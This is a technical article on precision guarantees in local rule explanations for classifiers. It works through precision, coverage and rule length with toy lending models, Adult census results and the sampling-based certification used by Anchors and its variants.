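# Precision Guarantees in Local Rule Explanations: Rule Length, Coverage and Simplification

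## Rules that explain one prediction: precision, coverage and length

A local rule explanation is an if-then rule that accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model. The model is usually a classifier, which takes the features of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and payment history, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "decline". The case whose prediction needs explaining is called the explained input. A rule for it might be "if the applicant has a steady job and no missed payments, the model approves". The explanation is local because it describes the model's behaviour only for this applicant and others who meet the same conditions.

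Such a rule would mislead its reader if the model often declined other applicants who met the conditions. Some methods therefore guarantee that nearly all inputs satisfying the rule get the same prediction, and the strictest methods guarantee this for all of them. These guarantees tend to produce long rules that apply to few people, and researchers have proposed several ways to simplify the rules afterwards.

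### Trees, forests and boosted trees

Much of this research concerns models built from decision trees. A decision tree tests an input's features in sequence, following a branch after each test until it reaches a leaf that holds a class. The tests along one path form a conjunction, so the tree already contains a rule for every input. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a tool for querying such trees, explains a prediction by giving the path that the input follows. One example uses Adult, a standard dataset of census records on which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The path gives the rule that if capital gain is at most 5,095.5, the education score is at most 12.5 and age is above 30.5, then the person earns no more than 50,000 dollars.

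A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each grown on its own random sample of the training data. The forest combines the trees' outputs by majority vote or, in the version that *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) describes, by averaging their class probabilities.

Boosted trees also come in large sets, but training builds them one after another and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Their leaves hold numbers instead of classes. In the two-class form that *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes, the model adds the numbers from all the trees to a fixed bias term, and the sign of the total gives the class.

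With a forest or a boosted model, the rule can't be read off a single tree. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) tuned a single decision tree, a forest and a boosted model on the Adult dataset. The single tree had about 105 root-to-leaf rules on average, the forest about 8,180 across 240 trees, and the boosted model about 4,228 across some 206 trees. An input follows one path in every tree, and normally no single path determines the prediction, so any short rule has to come from further analysis.

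### What counts as a rule, and how long it is

Let f be the classifier and x the explained input. A rule R is a conjunction of conditions, all of which x satisfies, paired with the prediction f(x). In *MAnchors*, by Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), a condition fixes one feature to one value, as in "marital status = married". Obregon's conditions instead test whether a feature is at most a threshold t or greater than t. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) counts a conjunction as a rule only if the model always gives the target output when the conjunction holds. A definition without this requirement is more useful for comparing guarantees, since it allows rules to have exceptions, which can be measured separately.

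The length of a rule is its number of conditions, which can exceed the number of features it mentions. The rule "x above 3 and x above 5" has two conditions on one feature, and the first is redundant because anything above 5 is also above 3. Two conditions on one feature can also both restrict which cases the rule covers. One rule that Takemura and Inoue drew from boosted trees on the Adult dataset requires at most 89.5 working hours a week, an age above 27.5, an age of at most 60.5 and a capital gain above 7,055.5. It has four conditions on three features, so its length is four. *Local Multi-Label Explanations for Random Forest* (2022) counts feature ranges instead, which gives the same rule a length of three. Lengths reported in different papers may therefore be in different units.

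### Precision and coverage

Let z be a random input from some stated distribution D. Then

precision(R) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies R )

coverage(R) = P( z satisfies R )

Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as x, and coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. Both definitions follow *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), whose algorithm uses samples to certify that a rule very probably reaches a chosen precision. The lowest precision a method accepts is its precision threshold, τ, which *Anchors* sets at 0.95. In older work on mining rules from data, "confidence" means nearly the same as precision, and "support" nearly the same as coverage.

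A small example makes the arithmetic visible. A lender records four yes/no features of each applicant, a, b, c and d. They are independent, and each is a yes for half of all applicants. The model approves when

3a + 2b + 2c + d ≥ 5

with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The applicant whose approval needs explaining has all four features, and so 8 points.

There are sixteen equally likely combinations of answers. In the eight with a, the applicant needs two more points. Either b or c supplies them, but d alone does not, so the model approves six. In the eight without a, the model approves only the combination with b, c and d, which total exactly 5 points. The model therefore approves seven of the sixteen combinations. Below, {a, b} stands for the rule "if a and b, the model approves", and the empty rule has no conditions.

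| Rule | Length | Approvals among the combinations covered | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 7 of 16 | 0.4375 | 1 |
| {a} | 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| {a, d} | 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| {a, b} | 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| {b, c, d} | 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.125 |

Adding either b or d to {a} halves its coverage, but only b raises its precision, by removing every exception. {a, b} and {b, c, d} both have no exceptions, and removing any condition from either rule would introduce at least one. The literature calls such rules sufficient reasons. {a, b} covers twice as many applicants as {b, c, d}. A full description of the applicant, {a, b, c, d}, also has precision 1, but covers one combination in sixteen. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a rule matching the explained input exactly is always valid but of little use.

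The lender's simple formula has the same form as a boosted tree model. It can be written as four trees with one test each, which add 3, 2, 2 and 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, plus a bias of −4.5. The total is positive exactly when the points reach 5. A single decision tree that tests a first and then b could make the same decisions. This applicant's path would end after those two tests, giving the rule {a, b}.

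In the example, each condition on a new feature halves the coverage because every feature is a coin toss. Real conditions vary more. A test that almost everyone passes makes a rule longer but barely reduces its coverage, so a longer rule from one method can cover more people than a shorter rule from another. On the Adult dataset, State and colleagues compared their tree-path rules with those of the Anchors algorithm at a minimum precision of 0.80. The path rules averaged 2.98 conditions and 0.607 coverage, while the Anchors rules averaged 1.62 conditions and 0.234 coverage. Part of that gap may come from which people received a rule, since the path method returned one for only 81 in 100 people and Anchors returned one for everyone.

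Both measures also depend on D. If every applicant with a also had b, the rule {a} would have precision 1 instead of 0.75, even with the same model. A precision figure therefore means little unless one knows which inputs it averages over. Some methods average over real records, others over artificial variations on the explained input. Artificial inputs can be impossible, and precision then partly reflects how the model treats people who cannot exist. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to five numerical features of Adult records and found that 72.86% of the results broke a physical constraint, for example that capital gain cannot be negative. With noise that kept the correlations between features, the figure was 73.20%.

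### Agreement with the model and truth about the world

A rule's precision depends on the model's predictions, not on whether applicants repay their loans. If a fifth of the people with a and b defaulted, the model would be wrong about that fifth, but {a, b} would still have precision 1 because the model approves everyone the rule covers.

Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model of 400 boosted trees that predicts whether people released from prison will be arrested again. One rule gave the prediction "re-arrested" for black, unmarried men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. High precision for this rule means that the model reliably predicts re-arrest for such men. It is not evidence that they will reoffend. Ribeiro and colleagues took the prominence of race and gender as a sign that the model would be unfair in bail decisions.

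The term "precision" can be confusing because in most of machine learning it refers to true labels. Obregon uses it in that sense, for the share of covered training records whose actual class matches the rule's prediction. Takemura and Inoue call agreement with the model "local-precision" to distinguish the two. Ribeiro and colleagues add "human precision", the share of correct answers among the cases where a person feels able to predict the model. Below, precision always means agreement with the model.

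The general term for such agreement is fidelity. If g is an explanation that yields predictions of its own, then

fidelity(g) = P( g(z) = f(z) )

again for a random z from a stated distribution. Inside the region a rule covers, its fidelity is simply its precision. The two come apart when someone uses the rule as a stand-in for the whole model, approving when it holds and declining when it does not. Used that way, {a} agrees with the lender's model on 13 of the 16 combinations, and so does {a, b}, though only one of them is free of exceptions. {a} wrongly approves two combinations and misses one, while {a, b} misses three.

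The same thing happens on real data. Takemura and Inoue reduced a decision tree for the Adult dataset to a single rule for high earners, to stand in for the tree. Whenever the rule predicted a high income, the tree did too, but the rule covered only 17% of the people the tree classed as high earners. The rule and the tree still agreed on 85% of people overall, because anyone the rule did not cover got the more common class by default. A rule can therefore have high fidelity across a population while applying to very few of the cases it was meant to describe.

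An average can also hide low fidelity close to the point being explained. For explanations that output probabilities, Burger measures disagreement as the mean squared difference from the model's probabilities. He fitted simple models around 50 points near the decision boundary of a neural network. The mean disagreement was 0.1094 close to the explained points, about double the 0.0536 across the full neighbourhoods. These figures measure agreement with the model, and a faithful explanation reproduces the model's mistakes, so Burger treats accuracy about the world as a separate question. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement in predictions external fidelity, and points out that an explanation can have it while reaching its answers by a different process from the model's.

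### Three things to want from one rule

A loan officer who uses the rule {b, c, d} will never be wrong when it applies, but it covers only one applicant in eight. The rule {a} covers half of all applicants but is wrong for one in four of those it covers. She may well prefer {a, b}, which has no exceptions, covers a quarter of applicants and takes two checks. The lender's formula happens to allow such a rule, but there may be none for a less favourable applicant or a more complex model.

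The case for precision is that confident mistakes are worse than admitted ignorance. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people hardly understand a model if they keep thinking they know what it will do and keep being wrong. Coverage determines whether the explanation applies to anyone besides the explained applicant. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) consider shrinking the region around an input until a model simple enough to read is also accurate there. They ask how useful the result would be and answer "Probably not much". Somebody also has to read the rule and check each condition, so shorter rules should take less effort.

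A method can fix some of precision, coverage and length and let the others vary, and the choice depends on who will use the rule. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe some tasks that cap complexity and seek accuracy, and others that require a minimum accuracy and study the trade-off between complexity and coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues set a minimum precision, τ, and look for the rule with the highest coverage that meets it. An auditor who must not misreport the model has reason to set τ high, while someone who wants a rule of thumb could accept a lower value.

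Requiring higher precision makes rules longer and reduces their coverage. When State and colleagues ran Anchors on 100 people from the Adult dataset and raised the precision threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, the average rule grew from 1.62 conditions to 2.66, and its coverage fell from 0.234 to 0.174. The strictest rules for random forests can be far longer. Takemura and Inoue found that one kind averaged more than 100 conditions on the same dataset, and suggested that simplification might help.

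Simplifications differ in how they affect length, coverage and precision. Dropping d from {a, d} shortens the rule and doubles its coverage without lowering its precision. Dropping b from {a, b} adds just as much coverage but lowers precision from 1 to 0.75. Dropping "x above 3" from "x above 3 and x above 5" shortens the rule but leaves its coverage unchanged. Relaxing "x above 5" to "x above 4" can increase coverage, although the rule stays the same length. How much longer must a rule be, and how much coverage must it lose, to guarantee precision? How much of either change can simplification undo before the guarantee has to weaken?

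## Why a higher precision threshold tends to lengthen rules and narrow coverage

The usual account of what precision costs is short. To remove exceptions from a rule, a method adds conditions. Each condition excludes some inputs, so the rule ends up longer and covers fewer cases. That account combines four claims of very different strength:

- Adding a condition to a rule never raises its coverage. This is a theorem.
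- Raising the precision threshold never makes the widest acceptable rule wider or the shortest one shorter. This is also a theorem, but it applies only to the best rules, which a practical search may miss.
- Adding a condition raises precision. This is false in general, though often true.
- Shorter rules cover more inputs than longer ones. This is a tendency, and exceptions are easy to build.

### An added condition never widens a rule

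Take a rule R and add a condition k. Every input that satisfies both R and k also satisfies R. The longer rule therefore covers a subset of what R covers, and a subset cannot have a higher probability than the whole. In symbols,

coverage(R and k) = coverage(R) × P( z satisfies k | z satisfies R )

where the last factor is at most 1. It equals 1 when everything R covers already meets k, as when k is "x above 3" and R already contains "x above 5". The result holds for any model and any distribution D, as long as D stays the same for both rules.

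The Anchors algorithm, from Ribeiro and colleagues, builds candidate rules by adding one condition at a time. Adding a condition can never increase a rule's coverage, so once the algorithm has a rule that meets the precision threshold, it saves work by discarding any candidate with lower coverage.

### A stricter threshold leaves fewer rules to choose from

Let A(τ) be the set of all rules for the input x whose precision is at least τ, and let τ′ be a higher threshold. Any rule with precision of at least τ′ also has precision of at least τ, so A(τ′) lies inside A(τ). The widest rule in A(τ′) is therefore a member of A(τ) too, and so is the shortest. It follows that

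greatest coverage in A(τ′) ≤ greatest coverage in A(τ)

shortest length in A(τ′) ≥ shortest length in A(τ)

Neither set is empty, because a rule that fixes every feature at its value in x has precision 1. The proof doesn't depend on how precision changes as a rule grows, so it holds even when adding conditions lowers precision.

For the lender's applicant with a, b, c and d, there are sixteen possible rules. At a threshold of 0.7, twelve of them qualify, and the best is {a}, with one condition and a coverage of 0.5. At 0.8, only seven qualify, and the best are {a, b} and {a, c}, with two conditions and a coverage of 0.25. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 changes nothing, because all seven already have precision 1. A stricter threshold therefore lengthens the best rule and narrows its coverage in jumps, at the points where the previous best rule stops qualifying.

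A small increase in the precision threshold can make a rule much longer. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes/no features. A yes on the first feature is worth 1,000 points, a yes on any other is worth one, and the model gives a positive answer at 1,250 points. The input being explained has a yes on every feature. If a rule fixes only the first feature and fair coins decide the other 999, those features add about 500 points on average. Only 250 are needed, so the rule's precision is above 0.999999. A rule with no exceptions must hold even if every feature it leaves out is a no, so it needs 251 conditions, fixing the first feature and 250 others. Coverage drops from one half to 2⁻²⁵¹.

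Subercaseaux and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a trade-off between an explanation's size and confidence in it. They expect that a bank customer who asked for a 95% guarantee would hardly mind getting 94.9997%, but would mind a longer explanation. That is an assumption about customers, but the example shows how much an explanation's length can depend on a tiny difference in the threshold.

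Both inequalities are about the best rules available. The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so most methods take shortcuts, and a shortcut can return a rule with wider coverage at a stricter threshold. This can happen in an example from *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* by Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), which concerns one prediction of a small decision tree over three features with four, five and four possible values. If all combinations of values are equally likely, the rules that fix some of these features have the following precision and coverage.

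| Features fixed | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| x2 | 0.5625 | 0.2 |
| x3 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| x1, x2 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| x1, x3 | 0.8 | 0.0625 |
| x2, x3 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0.0125 |

A simple procedure starts from the full rule and tries to drop x3, then x2, then x1, making each drop permanent if the remaining rule still meets the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, it drops only x3 and returns {x1, x2}. Izza and colleagues use this example to show that the order of the drops matters, since {x3} alone would have met the threshold. At 0.78, the procedure has to keep x3, so it drops only x2 and returns {x1, x3}. The returned rule's coverage rises from 0.05 to 0.0625, while the best available coverage falls from 0.25 to 0.0625.

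In practice, shortcuts may still produce rules close to the best ones. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, studied Anchors for text, where a rule is a set of words that a document must contain. The standard implementation gave very similar output to a version that examines every possible set of words, keeps those whose estimated precision meets the threshold, and picks one of the shortest.

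### An extra condition can lower precision

A second, hypothetical lender records only whether an applicant has an existing loan (b) and whether the applicant has a guarantor (c). Its model rejects only applicants with a loan and no guarantor (b = 1, c = 0). All four combinations of b and c are equally likely. The applicant whose approval needs explaining has both a loan and a guarantor.

| Rule | Approvals among the combinations covered | Precision | Coverage |
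|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| {b} | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {c} | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {b, c} | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

With no information about an applicant, the probability of approval is 0.75. An existing loan reduces it to 0.5. This applicant has a loan, and only the guarantor makes up for it. At a threshold of 0.75, the empty rule therefore qualifies, but the longer rule {b}, which contains only the loan condition, does not.

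The reason is that a rule's precision is a weighted average. Among the inputs that R covers, let s be the share that meet a further condition k. Let p₁ be the share with the same prediction as x among those that meet k, and p₀ the share among those that do not. Then

precision(R) = s × p₁ + (1 − s) × p₀

Adding k to the rule replaces this average with p₁. Precision rises if p₁ is greater than p₀ and falls if it is smaller. For the existing loan, p₁ is 0.5 and p₀ is 1.

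For a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, we can tell in advance which conditions will help. Subercaseaux and colleagues call a feature "helping" if its value in the explained input pushes the total towards the predicted class, and "hurting" if it pushes the total away. When features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixing a helping feature never lowers precision and fixing a hurting one never raises it. One of their models has five features with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and predicts the positive class when the total is at least 5. The explained input is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which gives a total of 6. Fixing only the first feature gives a precision of 1/2. Also fixing the third feature at 0 raises precision to 7/8, because it rules out the −3. Fixing the second feature at 0 instead lowers precision to 3/8, because it rules out the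 +1.

Precision never fell in the first lender's example because the applicant had a yes on all four features, and every yes added points. For linear models under the same coin-toss assumption, a search that fixes features in order from most to least helpful will reach the shortest acceptable rule at any threshold.

Other models have no such ordering. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), Arenas, Barceló and colleagues give an example with three yes/no features and an explained input that has a yes on each. The tree gives a positive answer to every input except the three that differ from the explained input in exactly one feature. The empty rule has a precision of 5/8. Fixing any one feature lowers it to 1/2, fixing any two leaves it there, and fixing all three raises it to 1. Suppose the threshold is 5/8 and a method starts from the full rule, removing one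 condition at a time. It can't remove any condition, because each single removal lowers the precision to 1/2, even though removing all three at once would meet the threshold.

At a threshold of exactly 1 this cannot happen. If a rule has no exceptions, any longer version of it covers a subset of the same inputs and so has none either. So if no single condition can be removed, no group of conditions can be. Below 1, a method may have to check whole groups, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of conditions. For a single decision tree, an efficient algorithm can find a rule with no exceptions and no removable conditions. Arenas and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can do the same for every lower threshold unless P = NP, which would make many apparently hard problems easy. Typical trees seem to be much easier than the worst case. Izza and colleagues cite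 earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the rules that survived one-at-a-time removal also had no removable group.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that adding a feature never lowers the average precision over all the inputs one might explain, provided the method fixes the same set of features for every input, each at that input's own value. For the second lender, with no features fixed, the three approved combinations each have a precision of 0.75 and the declined one has 0.25, for an average of 0.625. Once b is fixed, the two combinations without a loan have a precision of 1 and the two with a loan have 0.5. The average rises to 0.75, even though the precision for the applicant with both a loan and a guarantor falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

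The general proof needs only a little algebra. Take a group of inputs that share the same values on the fixed features, and suppose a share p of them are approved. An approved member of the group has precision p and a declined one has 1 − p, so the group's average is

p² + (1 − p)²

This is lowest when the group is evenly split and highest when it is unanimous. Because the curve bends upwards, the average across smaller groups is never lower than the value for the original group. Lopardo and colleagues are right to say only that smaller anchors have lower precision "in general", since the average doesn't guarantee that a longer rule will be more precise for a single decision.

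### A short rule can be narrower than a long one

Removing a condition from a rule never reduces its coverage. But two rules of different lengths often have no conditions in common, and then their lengths alone don't determine which covers more inputs. For example, a single condition that 10% of inputs meet gives a coverage of 0.1, while three independent conditions, each met by 90% of inputs, give a coverage of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

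Work on Anchors has alternated between optimising rule length and optimising coverage. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which presents an early version of the method, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin looked for the shortest rule that met the precision threshold, reasoning that longer rules would "naturally" cover less. By 2018 they had weakened this claim to say that short anchors were "likely" to have higher coverage, and they changed the search to optimise coverage directly. The default implementation for text went back to minimising length. Lopardo and colleagues explain that coverage can take a lot of computation and that there is often no collection of documents to compute it on. They too write only that shorter anchors "tend to" cover more.

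The effect of a higher threshold depends on whether a method looks for the shortest rule or the one with the widest coverage. Suppose the one-condition rule with coverage 0.1 has a precision of 0.9, the three-condition rule with coverage 0.729 has a precision of 0.96, and no other rule of three conditions or fewer reaches 0.9. A method that looks for the shortest rule returns the one-condition rule at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.95 it must return the three-condition rule, and coverage rises more than sevenfold. If the two precisions are swapped, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 could force a method that looks for the widest coverage to go from three conditions down to one. Even with a perfect search, then, a higher threshold cannot improve the measure the method optimises, but it may improve the other.

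### What happened on census data

The theorems allow exceptions, so only an experiment can show how a higher threshold affects the rules a method returns. In the Adult test described earlier, State and colleagues also ran Anchors at a threshold of 0.90 and reported the precision of the rules it returned. They used it to explain a set of boosted trees and left its other settings at their defaults. Each figure is an average over 100 inputs.

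| Threshold | Length | Coverage | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.62 | 0.234 | 0.887 |
| 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.225 | 0.893 |
| 0.95 | 2.66 | 0.174 | 0.930 |

The average rule grew longer and covered less each time the precision threshold rose, but most of the change came between 0.90 and 0.95. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 added ten conditions in total across the 100 rules, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 added 94. Many of the rules found at 0.80 probably already met the 0.90 threshold, since their average precision was 0.887. From 0.80 to 0.95, the average rule became 64% longer and lost about a quarter of its coverage.

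Measured precision rose much less than the threshold did, from 0.887 to 0.930. At the strictest setting, the average was below the 0.95 that Anchors was supposed to guarantee, so at least some of the rules fell short. Anchors estimates precision from samples, so sampling error is one possible cause. The bottom row therefore shows rule length and coverage at about 0.93 precision, and rules that reached 0.95 might have been longer or covered fewer instances. The test covers only one dataset and one model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

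State and colleagues tested their own method, REASONX, at the same three thresholds, and its coverage rose as the threshold increased. In this test, its path rules came from a small decision tree trained to imitate the boosted model. The results below are for a tree at most three tests deep. The last column is the average coverage over all 100 inputs, counting an input without a rule as zero.

| Threshold | Inputs that received a rule | Average coverage of those rules | Average over all inputs |
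|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 81% | 0.607 | 0.492 |
| 0.90 | 76% | 0.645 | 0.490 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 0.694 | 0.486 |

When the threshold rises, Anchors searches for a different rule. REASONX cannot, because its tree is fixed and each input follows only one path through it. If the leaf at the end of that path does not reach the required confidence, REASONX returns nothing. Between the first row and the last, eleven inputs lost their rules. Judging from the figures, those rules had an average coverage of only about 0.05, so removing them raised the average even though no rule became wider. State and colleagues also attribute the rise to the smaller number of answers. Trees of depth four and five show the same pattern, with coverage rising among the inputs that received a rule and falling slightly over all 100.

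A method can thus raise its average coverage and precision by giving no rule for the inputs it handles worst. Thresholds can be compared fairly by counting missing rules as zero, as in the last column, or by using only the inputs that received a rule at every threshold. Counting missing rules as zero also helps when comparing two methods. At a threshold of 0.80, it gives path rules an average coverage of 0.492, against 0.234 for Anchors, so missing rules account for less than a third of the gap between the two.

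## How Anchors certifies precision from samples

For the lender's small model, we could calculate precision by listing all sixteen combinations of answers. Most real models have far too many possible inputs for that. Anchors instead estimates a rule's precision under a perturbation distribution D, without using the model's internals. It draws altered versions of the explained input from D, has the model classify them, and measures how often the prediction stays the same.

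The estimate can be too high by luck. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ask for a rule that is precise enough with high probability. Among all rules R that the explained input satisfies, the task is to

maximise coverage(R) subject to P( precision(R) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With τ at its usual 0.95, they set δ to 0.05. A rule's true precision is a fixed number, so the outer probability comes from the random choice of samples. An anchor that meets the threshold may still fail on up to 5% of the inputs it covers, and the test also has up to a 5% chance of accepting a rule that misses the threshold.

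### Building a rule one condition at a time

The search starts from the empty rule and works in rounds. In each round, it does the following:

1. It extends every rule it kept from the previous round by one condition, in every possible way.
2. It drops any candidate that does not cover more than the best anchor found so far.
3. It keeps the B remaining candidates that seem most precise.
4. It accepts those whose precision it can certify to be above τ, and remembers the accepted rule with the highest coverage.

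The search ends when no candidates remain. Ribeiro and colleagues set B, the beam width, to 10. If B were 1, the search could never undo a poor early choice.

For the lender's applicant, the first round produces {a}, {b}, {c} and {d}, with precisions of 0.75, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.5. None reaches 0.95. The second round tests all six pairs. {a, b} and {a, c} have no exceptions, while the other four pairs have a precision of 0.75. The search can stop once it accepts {a, b}, which has a coverage of 0.25, because every rule with three conditions has a coverage of only 0.125.

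Picking the most precise candidates takes many calls to the model. Anchors reduces the number of calls by using KL-LUCB, a method from research on multi-armed bandits. In the bandit problem it addresses, the goal is to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Here, each candidate rule is a machine. Each play draws one altered input that satisfies the rule, and the machine pays out if the model's prediction stays the same.

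KL-LUCB keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. To find the single best candidate, it repeatedly draws one more sample for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the first candidate's lower bound. Clearly bad candidates therefore use few samples. The version that keeps B rules works similarly.

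Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1, which is twice the distance between the threshold and perfect precision. With a beam width of 1, the search could keep a candidate with a precision of 0.90 and discard one with 0.99. Keeping ten candidates makes this less likely.

### How certification can lengthen a rule

The search accepts a rule only when the lower confidence bound on its precision is above τ. Suppose 99 of 100 samples keep the original prediction. The estimate is 0.99, but the lower bound at δ = 0.05 is only about 0.944, so the search has to draw more samples. By a standard one-sided Chernoff estimate, certifying a rule with true precision p takes about

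n = ln(1/δ) / KL(p, τ)

samples, where

KL(p, τ) = p ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

The quantity KL(p, τ) measures how easily samples can distinguish a precision of p from one of τ. It shrinks quickly as p approaches τ. With τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these figures:

| True precision | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 0.99 | about 120 |
| 0.98 | about 250 |
| 0.97 | about 610 |
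| 0.96 | about 2,660 |
| 0.955 | about 11,000 |

A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 meets the definition, but no number of samples can be expected to certify it. Certification would take many more samples with the Hoeffding bounds that Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2016 to compare candidates, about 940 at a precision of 0.99 and about 15,000 at 0.96. Those bounds do not account for how little proportions close to 1 vary from sample to sample.

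The table also assumes a single test. A search that tests many rules has more chances to accept a bad one by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 100 tests, each test could have a risk of only 0.05%. Certification would then take about 310 samples at a precision of 0.99 and 6,750 at 0.96.

Sampling can take a long time, and one remedy Ribeiro and colleagues suggest is to cap the number of samples. A cap makes the test stricter than τ alone. With 1,000 samples, a rule needs an observed precision of about 0.966 to pass at τ = 0.95. A rule with two conditions and a true precision of 0.96 usually fails this test, so the search adds a third condition. If half the covered inputs meet that condition and precision rises to 0.99, the longer rule will probably pass. The user then gets a rule with an extra condition and half the coverage, although the shorter rule's true precision was already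 above τ.

Sampling error can also add conditions that have nothing to do with the model. For text, Lopardo and colleagues proved that a search using exact precision never includes a word the model ignores. The standard implementation estimates precision from samples, so it can include such words.

### When no short rule passes

If every shorter rule fails, Anchors can return the rule that fixes every feature at its value in the explained input, so the search always ends. With twelve independent features that each take five equally likely values, that rule would cover about one input in 244 million.

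The fallback works only if the conditions fix exact values. Alibi, an open-source library with its own version of Anchors, sorts numerical features into ranges, so a condition might read "age between 28 and 37". If the model's prediction changes at 33, even a rule that fixes the range of every feature can have exceptions. Alibi's documentation warns that, for this reason, some inputs have no rule that meets the threshold. For those inputs, the library returns the rule with the highest coverage, even though it is not a valid anchor. Users therefore need to check the precision reported with each rule.

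At the other extreme, Alibi can return an empty rule with a coverage of 1. This happens when the model makes the same prediction for almost any input, and the documentation describes it as typical of very imbalanced datasets. An empty rule applies to every input, so it gives no reason specific to the one being explained.

### Short rules made of rare words

The default text implementation looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage. For one positive restaurant review, Lopardo and colleagues show the anchor "great", "not", "bad", "fine", with a precision of 0.97. These four words occur together in 12% of the reviews.

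The two aims can conflict when some words are rarer than others. Many text models multiply a word's count by a weight that is larger for words found in fewer documents. For linear models of this kind, Lopardo and colleagues showed that an exhaustive version of Anchors adds words roughly in order of the model's coefficient times this weight, which gives rare words an advantage.

In a collection of 999 documents, a word that appears in nine of them has a weight of about 5.6, and one that appears in 499 has a weight of about 1.7. With equal coefficients, the rare word raises the model's score more than three times as much. It might meet the precision threshold by itself, while a rule made of common words needs two. The one-word rule would cover 0.9% of documents, and the two-word rule would cover about 25% if its words are independent and each appears in half the documents. A search for the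 shortest rule returns the rare word, while one for the highest coverage returns the pair.

When several rules tie for shortest, the official implementation chooses one at random, according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023). Ties are common when the model is confident, because many different words are enough to preserve the prediction. In one test, Lopardo and colleagues compared the anchors for a linear model on Yelp reviews with the words their theory predicted. The overlap, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets, averaged 0.35 over all positively classified reviews, but 0.80 over those to which the model gave a probability below 0.75.

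### Reusing rules from earlier inputs

Anchors spends most of its running time sampling, and much of the work repeats from one input to the next. MAnchors, by Yu and colleagues, saves an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8 from each search. When a similar input arrives, it replaces each condition in the saved rule with the closest match in the new input, so "best" could become "nice". It then adds conditions until the rule reaches the usual precision threshold.

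The savings were greatest for Llama 3 8B, a language model that Yu and colleagues used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The average time per explanation fell from 513 seconds to 59, with 87% fewer samples. For three models trained on the Adult data, explanations took about half as long.

MAnchors ran faster but produced longer rules. For Llama, the average length rose from 4.34 conditions to 5.39, or 24%, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Only the difference in length is well outside the reported margins of error. Yu and colleagues had chosen settings that maximised speed while keeping the average change in length below 25% and in coverage below 10%. With a different language model, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13 on one dataset and from 0.50 to 0.48 on another. Yu and colleagues attribute the longer rules to saved inputs that were not similar enough to the new one. Conditions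 borrowed from those inputs fit the new one poorly, so MAnchors has to add others to compensate.

These comparisons may also use a weaker guarantee than the original. Yu and colleagues report using δ = 0.6, which by their definition requires only 40% confidence that a rule meets the threshold. They call this the default, but Ribeiro and colleagues used δ = 0.05.

### A guarantee about altered inputs

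The Anchors guarantee applies only to the perturbation distribution, however many samples are drawn. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the rule's conditions fixed and take all the other values together from a validation record. This preserves the correlations among those other values, but they may not fit the fixed ones. If a rule fixes "relationship = husband", for example, the remaining values could come from a woman's record. When they applied anchors to real test records, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across nine combinations of model and dataset, so the guarantee roughly held on real data.

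For text, the 2018 method replaces words with similar ones, but the official code by default gives each word outside the rule a 50% chance of being replaced with a meaningless placeholder. Lopardo and colleagues found that this can leave a necessary word out of the explanation. Suppose a model rates a review as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If the review uses each word once, Anchors includes both in the rule, because "good" alone has a precision of 0.5, as "very" disappears from half the altered copies.

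If the review instead uses "very" five times, all five disappear from only one copy in 32, so "good" alone has a precision of about 0.969 and passes. With four uses, its precision is 0.9375 and it fails. When Lopardo and colleagues ran the official code 100 times on such a review, "very" usually dropped out of the anchor at the fifth use. The model still rates any review with "good" and no "very" as negative, so the shorter rule doesn't hold for every review containing "good", though it seems to. Its precision is high only among altered copies of one review that repeats "very" five times.

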